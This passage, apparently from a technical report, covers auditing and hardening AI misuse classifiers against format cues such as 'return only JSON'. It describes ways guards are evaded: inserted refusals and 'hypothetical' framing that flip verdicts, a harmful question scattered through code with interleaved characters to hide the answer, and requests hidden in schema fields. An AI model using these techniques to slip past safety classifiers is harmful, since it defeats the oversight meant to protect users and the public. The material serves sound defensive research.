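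Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in *Compared to What?*, where they swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a language model whether the person was a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, although swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied far more between biographies, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20.

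A shift in the score matters most to an operator for harmless requests just below the threshold, so the number of verdicts that change depends on the original scores. When Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased replies that a guard had scored between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 24% to 83% of them. Verdicts rarely changed for replies the guard had confidently rated safe. An operator with a large log of scores can estimate how many new false alarms the phrase would cause by counting the requests within 0.5 log-odds of the threshold.

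This estimate assumes that the phrase affects high-scoring requests as much as others. The team can check this by editing the thousand highest-scoring harmless requests. This check also needs a control edit, because requests chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower after almost any change.

### A baseline chosen in advance

The study by Ali and colleagues also shows why an audit should test the classifier at the threshold the operator will use. Their system includes a classifier that scores proteins for resemblance to toxins. Toxins and harmless proteins can differ in amino-acid composition (how much of each amino acid they contain), so the classifier might have learned composition instead of function. Composition was a potential confounding feature here, much as format is in a misuse classifier.

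The researchers built a baseline that used only composition, the equivalent of a format-only baseline for requests. They also trained a version of their classifier to ignore composition. Its AUROC was 0.985, 0.054 higher than the baseline's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.099 for the difference. Judged by overall ranking, the classifier had clearly learned something besides composition.

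At a false positive rate of about 1.1%, however, the classifier's recall was 0.539, below the baseline's 0.562. Ali and colleagues had specified beforehand that the confidence interval for the classifier's recall must exclude the baseline's figure. The interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91, so the classifier failed the test, and they claimed an advantage only in ranking.

The test set had too few harmless proteins for this result to show that the classifier was worse than the baseline. Only four of the 362 scored above the threshold. Adding or removing one false alarm changes the false positive rate by 0.28 percentage points, so a few proteins determined the threshold, and recall varied greatly with it. A larger harmless set might have shown an advantage or confirmed that there was none.

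If Ali and colleagues had chosen their measure after the test, they could have reported the AUROC and left out the recall. They acknowledge that readers can't fully verify that the criterion came first, because the evidence is the history of their own code repository. A team auditing its own classifier could avoid this doubt by giving the criteria to someone outside the team before the test.

### Edits that change more than the format

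Adding a format instruction can change what a request means, so a different score may be correct. For example, "output only the code" can turn a question about malware into a request for malware code. Reviewers should label the two versions separately, without knowing which is the original, and the team should set aside any pair whose labels differ. Those pairs can still be used to test whether the classifier detects a real change in what the user wants.

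Any added sentence also makes a request longer and may change the score for reasons unrelated to JSON. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence of the question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap were not clear evidence of bias.

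The control edit should be about as large as the edit under test, because larger edits generally have larger effects. In another test by Yang and colleagues, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers to one question about patients' care when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. As controls, they used paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit under test and, as a simpler alternative, a fixed irrelevant sentence. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of a matched paraphrase.

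For "return only JSON", the team could add a neutral sentence of the same length to the same 400 harmless requests. Suppose the classifier then flags 8 of them, so the neutral sentence accounts for 1 percentage point of the 6-point increase. The right comparison is then between the two edited versions. If 22 requests are flagged only with the JSON phrase and 2 only with the neutral sentence, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 4 in 100,000. The other 5 points are therefore probably due to the phrase itself.

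A neutral statement also differs from "return only JSON" in that it isn't a command. A second control that is a command, such as "Take your time with this", would show whether the classifier reacts to commands in general. The team should try several neutral sentences, since any one of them could happen to resemble harmful or harmless training examples.

Two further checks can confirm that the test detects a real effect and doesn't find one everywhere. When Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked a small Llama model whether the patient was male, 87% of its answers changed, as they should. Increasing the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answer. In a misuse audit, the equivalent checks would be to replace a harmless goal with a harmful one and to change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of a shop.

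Some edits are too complicated to make with a fixed sentence. To turn a chatty message into a terse developer prompt, for example, a team would probably use a language model, which may also change other things. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting every text twice. A team would have the model rewrite a chat message as a developer prompt, then rewrite that prompt as a chat message. The team would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. The model wrote both, so any tidying or characteristic wording it adds should affect them about equally and cancel out.

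Researchers tested the method on film reviews scored by a reward model, which rates the quality of text. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to switch the first letter from a vowel to a consonant or vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, so comparing the originals with single rewrites made it seem that beginning with a vowel lowered a review's score. With double rewrites, the estimated effect stayed close to zero however many typos there were.

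The errors from double rewriting cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under test. Neither condition is certain to hold for format. A model may remove more detail when it makes a message terse than it restores when it makes the message chatty again, so people still need to read a sample of the results. Double rewriting is unnecessary for a short instruction that a program can append.

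### UNMASK, an automated audit

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of this procedure, including the search for cues. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first". For a misuse classifier, a rule might test whether a request contains both "only" and the name of a data format. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description.

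The program next tests whether each rule is linked to a label. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, GPT-4o generated 625 rules, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate rules were removed. Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests. If no rule were linked to any label, about 26 of those tests would still have a p-value below 0.05. UNMASK therefore uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. It then repeats the test on the 30% of examples it had held back, and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. It keeps the ten highest-scoring rules.

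The remaining steps test whether a trained model uses these cues. UNMASK first looks at counter-examples, which contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it usually accompanies. A model that relies on "never" as a sign of contradiction should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when the word is present. This screening takes little work because it needs no new text, but the examples with the cue may also differ in other ways.

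For each cue that passes, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it while keeping the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without access to the original label. If the new label differs from the original, GPT-4o edits the example again. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

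| Data | Model tested | Cues the model used |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | BERT | 9 of 10 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | RoBERTa | 6 of 10 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 of 10 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 0 of 5 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 0 of 8 |

On MultiNLI, the program found two known cues, word overlap and negation, without being given them in advance. Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of the associated label by up to 15 points. RoBERTa did not use three cues that BERT used, although both had the same training data.

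The cue with the highest odds ratio, about 10, combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. It failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses the cue. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the test may have missed a real effect. Removing the cue lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 for ordinary negation words, but the test had only 27 pairs for this cue, compared with 421 for negation.

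The film reviews are a better example of cues that a model doesn't need. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly linked to the labels, with an average odds ratio of about 5. But when GPT-4o removed them and kept the reviewer's opinion the same, BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 percentage point on average, presumably because the rest of the review still conveyed the opinion. A misuse classifier might likewise be trained on data full of "return only JSON" and still classify requests by their content.

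In the toxicity data, six of the ten cues involved words for groups of people, such as religions or ethnicities. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 49 points. A simpler search for the ten single words most associated with toxicity found only insults. UNMASK found insults too, and removing words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at 67 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model's use of them isn't necessarily a flaw.

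Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of the procedure to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, without testing a model. In one part of the collection, answers with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points were more likely to be rejected, with odds ratios of about 6 for each. In another, answers with section headings were more likely to be preferred. The search can therefore find cues in length and layout as well as in wording. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed, which could mean that no such cues existed or that the rules couldn't capture them.

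A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. One full run on MultiNLI cost about $9.54 in API fees. When several cues occurred in the same text, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the effect measured for each cue is an upper limit. The method also can't find cues that no simple rule describes, such as a vague similarity to prompts written by one research team.

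If UNMASK were used on a misuse classifier, the second model would have to judge whether an edited request was still harmful, which would make it a misuse classifier too. If it reacted to format in the same way as the classifier under test, it might reject the edits that would reveal the classifier's reliance on format. People should therefore review a sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones.

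### Tests on real traffic

Benchmark requests may differ from what users send, so the team should repeat the paired test on recent traffic. It can remove format instructions from requests that contain them, leaving the rest of the prompt intact, and add them to requests that don't. In agent traffic, the instruction may be in a system message or a tool description, and the team should make the edit wherever the instruction would normally appear in the classifier's input. If developers set the format through an API parameter, the team should first check whether the classifier receives that parameter.

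When only about 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers can concentrate on the requests that the classifier flags in either version instead of labeling every request. In the worked example, that would be 30 of the 400.

Comparing how often the classifier flags unedited requests with and without a format instruction can mislead, because those requests also differ in subject, length and sender. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences can badly bias simple comparisons of texts, and proposes a statistical correction for the other content. Where a team can edit the requests, a paired test avoids most of the problem.

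Results for each segment matter because format instructions are more common in some segments than in others. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests, and "return only JSON" raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.7% in every segment.

| Segment | Requests | Share with the phrase | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 700,000 | 2% | 84 | 0.12 |
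| API | 250,000 | 40% | 600 | 2.4 |
| Agents | 50,000 | 60% | 180 | 3.6 |

The phrase causes 864 extra false alarms, which raises the overall rate from 0.1% to about 0.19%. A team that tested only chat traffic would see a rise to about 0.11% and might reasonably ignore it. In practice the phrase's effect may also differ between segments. For example, agent requests are often long, and a classifier that averages over tokens would react less to a short phrase in them.

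### What outsiders can test

An outsider can run the paired test if the classifier is available through an interface. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services accepted between 1 and 25 queries per second. Even at the slowest rate, the 8,000 pairs needed to detect an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% would take less than five hours.

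Auditing is harder when the classifier is part of a chatbot. The auditor may see only that a request failed, without knowing whether a classifier blocked it or the main model refused. Sending thousands of harmful requests could also get the auditor's account suspended, so outsiders may find false alarms easier to measure than recall.

If the classifier is itself a general-purpose language model, it may decline to give a verdict, and the auditor has to decide beforehand how to count those cases. When Ali and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to screen proteins, it declined for 76% of the toxin-like ones and 7% of the harmless ones. Its recall was 0.28 if they left out the declined cases and 0.83 if they counted them as flags. A format instruction could change how often a model declines as well as the verdicts it gives.

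Providers can also change a model without notice. An outsider should therefore send both versions of a request at about the same time, in random order, and repeat some unedited requests later to check whether they get the same verdicts.

Different kinds of access allow different parts of the audit.

| Access | What it adds | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts through an interface | Paired tests of false alarms and, where permitted, recall | Effects that don't cross the threshold |
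| Scores through an interface | Small shifts in score, from fewer requests | The classifier's activations and training data |
| Weights | Tests at any threshold, inspection of activations, further training | The original training data and live traffic |
| Training data and traffic logs | Counts of cues by label, tests by segment | The activations, unless the auditor also has the weights |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least access to a system's outputs, and that testing outputs has the advantage of measuring how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can examine a system much more thoroughly if they also have its weights, training data and documentation. The two positions are compatible when the audit concerns format.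 Paired tests through an interface can show that "return only JSON" changes a classifier's verdicts, which is what an affected developer most needs to know. They can't show whether the cause is one dataset, the original language model or a rule that the operator added. To trace the effect to a dataset, an auditor would need to retrain the classifier without it, as Fomin did to calculate retention.

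## Ways to reduce reliance on format, and their costs

If an audit shows that "return only JSON" changes a classifier's verdicts, the developer can change the training data, the weight each example gets in training, the text the classifier reads, or the classifier itself. Adding matched negatives is the most direct remedy, but in Kale and Vishwanath's experiments it helped mostly with the formats the new examples covered. Other remedies need fewer new examples, or might also work for formats nobody thought to include. Researchers have tested almost none of these other remedies on output-format instructions, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other cues.

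### Giving rare combinations more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples has little influence on the result. The earlier example of 10,000 training requests contains four groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With "return only JSON" | 1,901 | 149 |
| Without it | 2,949 | 5,001 |

Only 1.5% of the requests are harmless and contain the phrase, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be 98.5% accurate.

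Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues presented in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. If the classifier starts to flag harmless requests because they mention JSON, those requests gain weight until the phrase stops being useful. A large network can defeat this method by memorising the training data, because its loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples.

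A simpler version fixes the weights in advance so that all four groups count equally. Each harmless request with the phrase then counts about 34 times as much as a harmless request without it, and the odds ratio between phrase and label falls to 1 from about 22. Reweighting by label alone would leave the odds ratio at 22, because it changes the weight of all harmful requests by the same factor. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of training on data with few harmful examples, including heavier weights and repeated sampling. None was best for all five classifiers. None would remove a format shortcut either, because all six correct only for the rarity of one label.

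Deep feature reweighting changes much less of the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal-sized groups. This works if the network has learned the relevant feature but gives it too little weight. A linear probe has only one layer, so the method amounts to retraining it on balanced data.

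Both methods require someone to name the cue that defines the groups. Balancing requests for JSON does nothing about requests for CSV. Each additional cue doubles the number of groups, so ten cues and two labels would give 2,048 groups, most of them probably empty. Developers can instead infer the groups from the errors of a first classifier, then give the examples it got wrong more weight when training a second. A classifier that relies on a cue will tend to misjudge harmless requests that contain it and harmful requests that don't, so its errors should roughly match the groups that need more weight.

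The errors also include mislabeled examples, and extra weight makes those more damaging. If 2% of the harmful requests containing the phrase were mislabeled as harmless, those 38 requests would make up a fifth of the smallest group. Labels for difficult requests can be much less reliable than that. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel difficult prompts from the training data of the guard model WildGuard, and the new labels matched the old ones only 72% of the time.

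Reweighting also can't help if a group is empty, a likely reason why it failed in Fomin's collection of mostly single-label datasets.

### Stating the requester's intent before the verdict

Requiring a classifier to state the requester's goal before its verdict might make it rely less on wording. Ferrao and colleagues tested this with 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier set of classifiers to judge. Annotators described each requester's goal in one sentence and labelled the prompt harmful or harmless. The researchers then used these annotations in four kinds of training.

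In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write the annotator's sentence followed by the label. In preference learning, it also learned to prefer the annotator's version to a wrong one from an earlier model. In distillation, a smaller model learned to imitate reasoning that a larger model had written when given the correct intent and label. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with the highest rewards more likely. One reward required only the right format and label, while the other also depended on how well the stated intent matched the annotator's.

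The table shows the average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on five safety benchmarks.

| Training | Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 |
| Preference learning, against intents that led to the wrong label | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Distillation with human-written intents | Gemma-3-12B | 0.822 |
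| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label and the intent | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 |

The best existing guard in the comparison scored 0.809, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without additional training. The preference-learning result somewhat overstates how well the method typically performs, because it comes from the run that did best on separate validation data. Ten preference-learning runs averaged 0.795, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning.

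Both versions of reinforcement learning made the model state an intent, so the gain from 0.818 to 0.836 measures only the effect of rewarding accurate intents. The distillation experiments compared training with and without stated intents, and training with them did better for 9 of 12 pairs of large and small models.

Most of the gain from the intent reward came from two benchmarks. The F1 score rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, but fell slightly on two of the other three. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, so the improvement suggests that the model relied less on vocabulary, but none of the benchmarks isolates the effect of format.

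The intent a model states can also depend on surface cues. After supervised fine-tuning, 69% of the model's errors on WildGuard's test set were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, and in many of these its sentence about the intent repeated the prompt's cover story. On ToxicChat, the model sometimes described a harmless goal correctly but flagged the request anyway, apparently because of a keyword. The model still has the whole prompt as input when it writes the label, so the label need not follow from the stated intent. About 30% of the errors remained under all the later methods the researchers examined.

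A developer could make the verdict depend on the stated intent by giving a second classifier only the first model's sentence about that intent. "Return only JSON" could then affect the verdict only by changing that sentence, and a paired test would reveal the change. But the second classifier would lose every detail the sentence left out, and an attacker who misled the first model would probably get past both.

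Stating an intent also takes time. The fine-tuned model took 4.66 milliseconds per prompt, while the best model, which wrote out its reasoning first, took 25.28. The annotations are also expensive and imperfect. Cohen's kappa for annotators' agreement on harm was 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Removing format instructions before classification

A program could delete format instructions, such as "return only JSON", from the classifier's copy of a request so that they can't affect the classification. The main model would still receive the full request. The developer should remove the same instructions from the classifier's training data, because otherwise the shortened requests may be unlike those it was trained on.

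No published study seems to have tested this exact remedy on a misuse classifier. Some systems standardise other features of a request. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), for example, translates prompts into English before passing them to its detector. The closest evidence is Liu's experiment on harmless documentation, where removing markup greatly reduced a detector's false alarms. However, that markup was part of the input rather than an instruction about how to format the answer.

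A related option is to rewrite all text in one standard format. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four guards on 100 replies that a language model had rewritten in three styles. Rewriting the replies as bullet points raised every guard's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, or one or two replies. Rewriting them as stories raised the share of harmful replies that one guard missed from 12% to 36%, although human annotators gave the same labels as before. The choice of standard format therefore matters, and a rewriting model adds delay and may change the meaning.

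Removing text can also change a classifier's verdicts. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted an agent's explanation of its next action and left the action unchanged, most of the guards that normally saw the explanation judged some actions differently. Some guards became stricter and others more lenient. A crude filter for JSON could also delete the material to be judged. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, reports tests in which the guard received an agent's history and planned action as a single JSON input.

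Ignoring format is most harmful when the format instruction itself carries the harm, as a schema with a field named "victim" might. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the whole harmful request into a field's description. In one attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the attacker scatters a harmful question through computer code and tells the model to put extra characters between the letters of its answer. That instruction concerns only form, but its purpose is to hide the answer from a classifier. Anthropic's earlier system deliberately treats such instructions as evidence of misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the system's input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

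Running the classifier on a request both with and without its format instructions doesn't solve the problem. If the system blocks the request when either version scores above the threshold, the format phrase still causes false alarms. If it blocks only when both do, attackers can still hide a request in the schema. A safer filter would delete only exact phrases from a fixed list, such as "return only JSON", since an attacker can't put new content into them. It would miss most other wordings, but a developer could choose the phrases that an audit had shown to cause false alarms.

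If the classifier is a general-purpose language model, the operator can tell it to ignore form, without changing the request. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on GPT-4o-mini as a judge of replies. They put a short refusal and a "hypothetical" framing in front of otherwise unchanged harmful replies. The judge changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" under one grading instruction, but only 1.7% under a shorter one that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing. The first instruction had also told it to judge content and not tone, so small differences in wording may matter and each version needs its own test.

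A judge that classifies requests could be instructed to ignore format unless the format changes what the answer would provide. This requires almost no extra resources and preserves the evidence in a schema. But it depends on the judge's ability to follow the instruction, and it can't be used with a probe, which doesn't take instructions.

### Larger classifiers and more varied training text

Developers can also try to make form uninformative in general by presenting both harmful and harmless examples in many ways. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generated requests and replies on those topics, and the team then varied them through translation, paraphrasing, different system prompts and jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. If the same transformations appear in both classes, they do little to help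 a classifier tell the classes apart.

At a fixed false positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks as the team increased the number of transformations, the amount of training data or the size of the classifier. Adding examples from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%. These experiments measured attacks caught and did not test whether an output-format instruction caused false alarms.

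The team left out data from automated attack generation when training its improved chemistry classifiers, because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels noisier. A developer who writes matched negatives could have the same problem if a harmless request is too similar to a harmful one in content as well as in form.

An early version of the system, which the team tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

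That overall rate was low, but rates differed widely between subjects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false alarms on both sets. The researchers concluded that the smaller classifiers didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

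This explanation concerns subject matter and may not apply to format. A small model can understand "return only JSON" and still have learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Some evidence suggests that size helps with surface cues too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* compared a small and a large guard from each of three families and found that an inserted refusal misled the small one more often, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that changing an action's format moved the error rates of the leading general-purpose models by at most 3.4 points, but those models also differ from specialised guards in their training.

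The 2026 successor mainly changed how the classifiers work together. In the system Cunningham and colleagues deployed, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. The new design probably accounts for only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, because a version of the older design had already reached 0.073%. These rates are averages over all traffic, so they don't show whether hard chemistry questions still cause many false alarms. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

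The second classifier also can't fully correct a shortcut in the probe. For the exchanges it reads, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

where both scores are in log-odds. If "return only JSON" raised the probe's score by 1, it would raise the final score by 0.55 even if the larger classifier ignored the phrase.

### Judging the reply as well as the request

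A model's reply can show what a request was for. If a program asks for JSON and the model returns a list of sorted customer emails, the list gives a classifier much better evidence of the request's purpose than the formatting instruction does.

Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models to measure how useful the reply is for judging misuse. The source datasets labelled about half of the prompts malicious, but a language-model judge labelled only 3.66% of the replies harmful. Whether a prompt got a harmful reply also depended heavily on the model, since 509 prompts got one from at least one model but only 18 got one from all seven.

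The team fine-tuned five classifiers to predict these labels from the prompt and reply, then tested them with and without the reply. Given only the prompt, four had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of their flags were wrong. With the reply, their precision rose to between 0.58 and 0.64, and their recall also rose. Llama Guard 3's precision rose from 0.07 to 0.75. All five were trained on examples with replies, so a classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better when tested without replies.

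The comparison also depends on whether the label describes the exchange or the user's intent. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's network and the model refuses, the exchange counts as safe, so a classifier that flags the prompt makes an error. An operator looking for people with harmful intent would count the same flag as correct.

A classifier that reads the reply can start judging it before it is complete. After the first 30% of the text, the classifiers had reached about 85% to 95% of their final performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. But a system that checks replies during generation may show the user some harmful text before it stops, unless it holds back the first part of each reply, which delays every answer. An attacker could also ask for a reply that opens with harmless text. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system end to end, so they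 did not measure how much harmful text it would let through.

Classifiers that read replies also rely on shortcuts. WildGuard, for example, tends to pass harmful replies that begin with a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in the training data of another guard, GuardReasoner, were labelled "harmful", so that data could teach it the same shortcut. Refusals inserted in the middle or at the end of a reply also misled the guards, so they weren't just reacting to the first few words. The insertions often changed a guard's verdict on harm without making it classify the reply as a refusal, which suggests that the two judgements partly depend on different components of the model.

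The researchers used that separation to design a repair that doesn't require retraining the guard. They learned an on-off switch for each of the network's computing units (its attention heads and neurons). The units left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, while those switched off had to reproduce its mistakes when run as a separate network. The researchers then permanently disabled the switched-off units, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

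Averaged over seven guards, at least one of three inserted refusals changed a correct verdict on 16.39% of harmful replies before the repair and 3.44% after it. The repair used refusals only at the start of replies, but it mostly worked for refusals at other positions too. It worked less well for the two GuardReasoner models, which still failed on 11.7% and 8.5% of harmful replies.

The average F1 score on ordinary replies hardly changed, but false positive rates, calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, rose for all seven guards. The average on WildGuard's test set went from about 3.7% to 5.8%, and the rate for the smallest Llama Guard 3 roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the guards flagging more replies of every kind. A developer who used this method against a format shortcut would need to check that it didn't add more false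 alarms than it removed. The method also requires access to the guard's weights and a cue that someone has already identified.

Other judges react to different kinds of framing. Zhou and colleagues found that a sentence presenting a harmful reply as university course material changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. None of their nine additions changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, a change within that guard's normal variation between runs. Pure commentary, such as a disclaimer, usually had much less effect than a sentence that made a new claim.

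A bare JSON reply has no room for a disclaimer or an apology outside the data. This could help a guard, because an attacker who asks for bare JSON also gives up the framing that misleads the guard. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the most effective framing for each of the two vulnerable judges changed no verdicts on replies about malware and hacking. The researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends less well with code-like content. But GPT-4o-mini had only 17 such replies, so its true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%.

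The missing prose could be a disadvantage for harmless replies if a guard has learned that safe replies contain explanations, warnings or refusals, because a plain block of data has none of these. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results with shell commands make this a realistic concern. However, their guards classified an agent's actions, which were already in JSON, so the experiment doesn't show how a guard for ordinary replies would treat JSON. A schema can also bring framing back through a field called "disclaimer". Developers should therefore test a reply-reading guard on the same harmless and harmful content in both prose and JSON.

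### The price of ignoring format

Making a classifier fully invariant to format discards real evidence if attackers use an instruction more often than other people do, though the loss may be small. Suppose again that "return only JSON" appears in 40% of harmful live requests and 20% of harmless ones, but in 30% of harmful training examples and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the classifier's content scores are normally distributed in each class, with equal standard deviations and means three standard deviations apart, and that content and format are independent within each class. The table compares three ways of weighting the phrase, each with a threshold that gives an overall false positive rate of 0.1%.

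| Weight given to the phrase | Recall | False positive rate with the phrase | False positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Correct for live traffic | 47.8% | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Learned from the training data | 45.8% | 0.36% | 0.04% |

In this example, ignoring the phrase lowers recall by 1.4 percentage points. Giving it the correct weight recovers those points, but harmless requests with the phrase then cause false alarms about three times as often as those without it. With the weight learned from the training data, they cause false alarms about ten times as often, and recall is lower than when the classifier ignores the phrase, so overreliance on format is worse for both security and developers.

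The phrase would add more if content were a weaker guide or if attackers and other users differed more in how often they use it. To weight the phrase correctly, an operator must also estimate how often it appears in harmful live requests, which are rare. With 100 confirmed cases, an observed share of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%, so the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. Attackers could then change their wording and make the estimate obsolete.

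If an operator can't reliably estimate how much weight a common instruction such as "return only JSON" should get, it is therefore better to make the classifier ignore the instruction than to keep the weight it learned in training. This doesn't apply to an instruction to encode the answer, or to a schema that names victims, because those formats help show what the requester wants.
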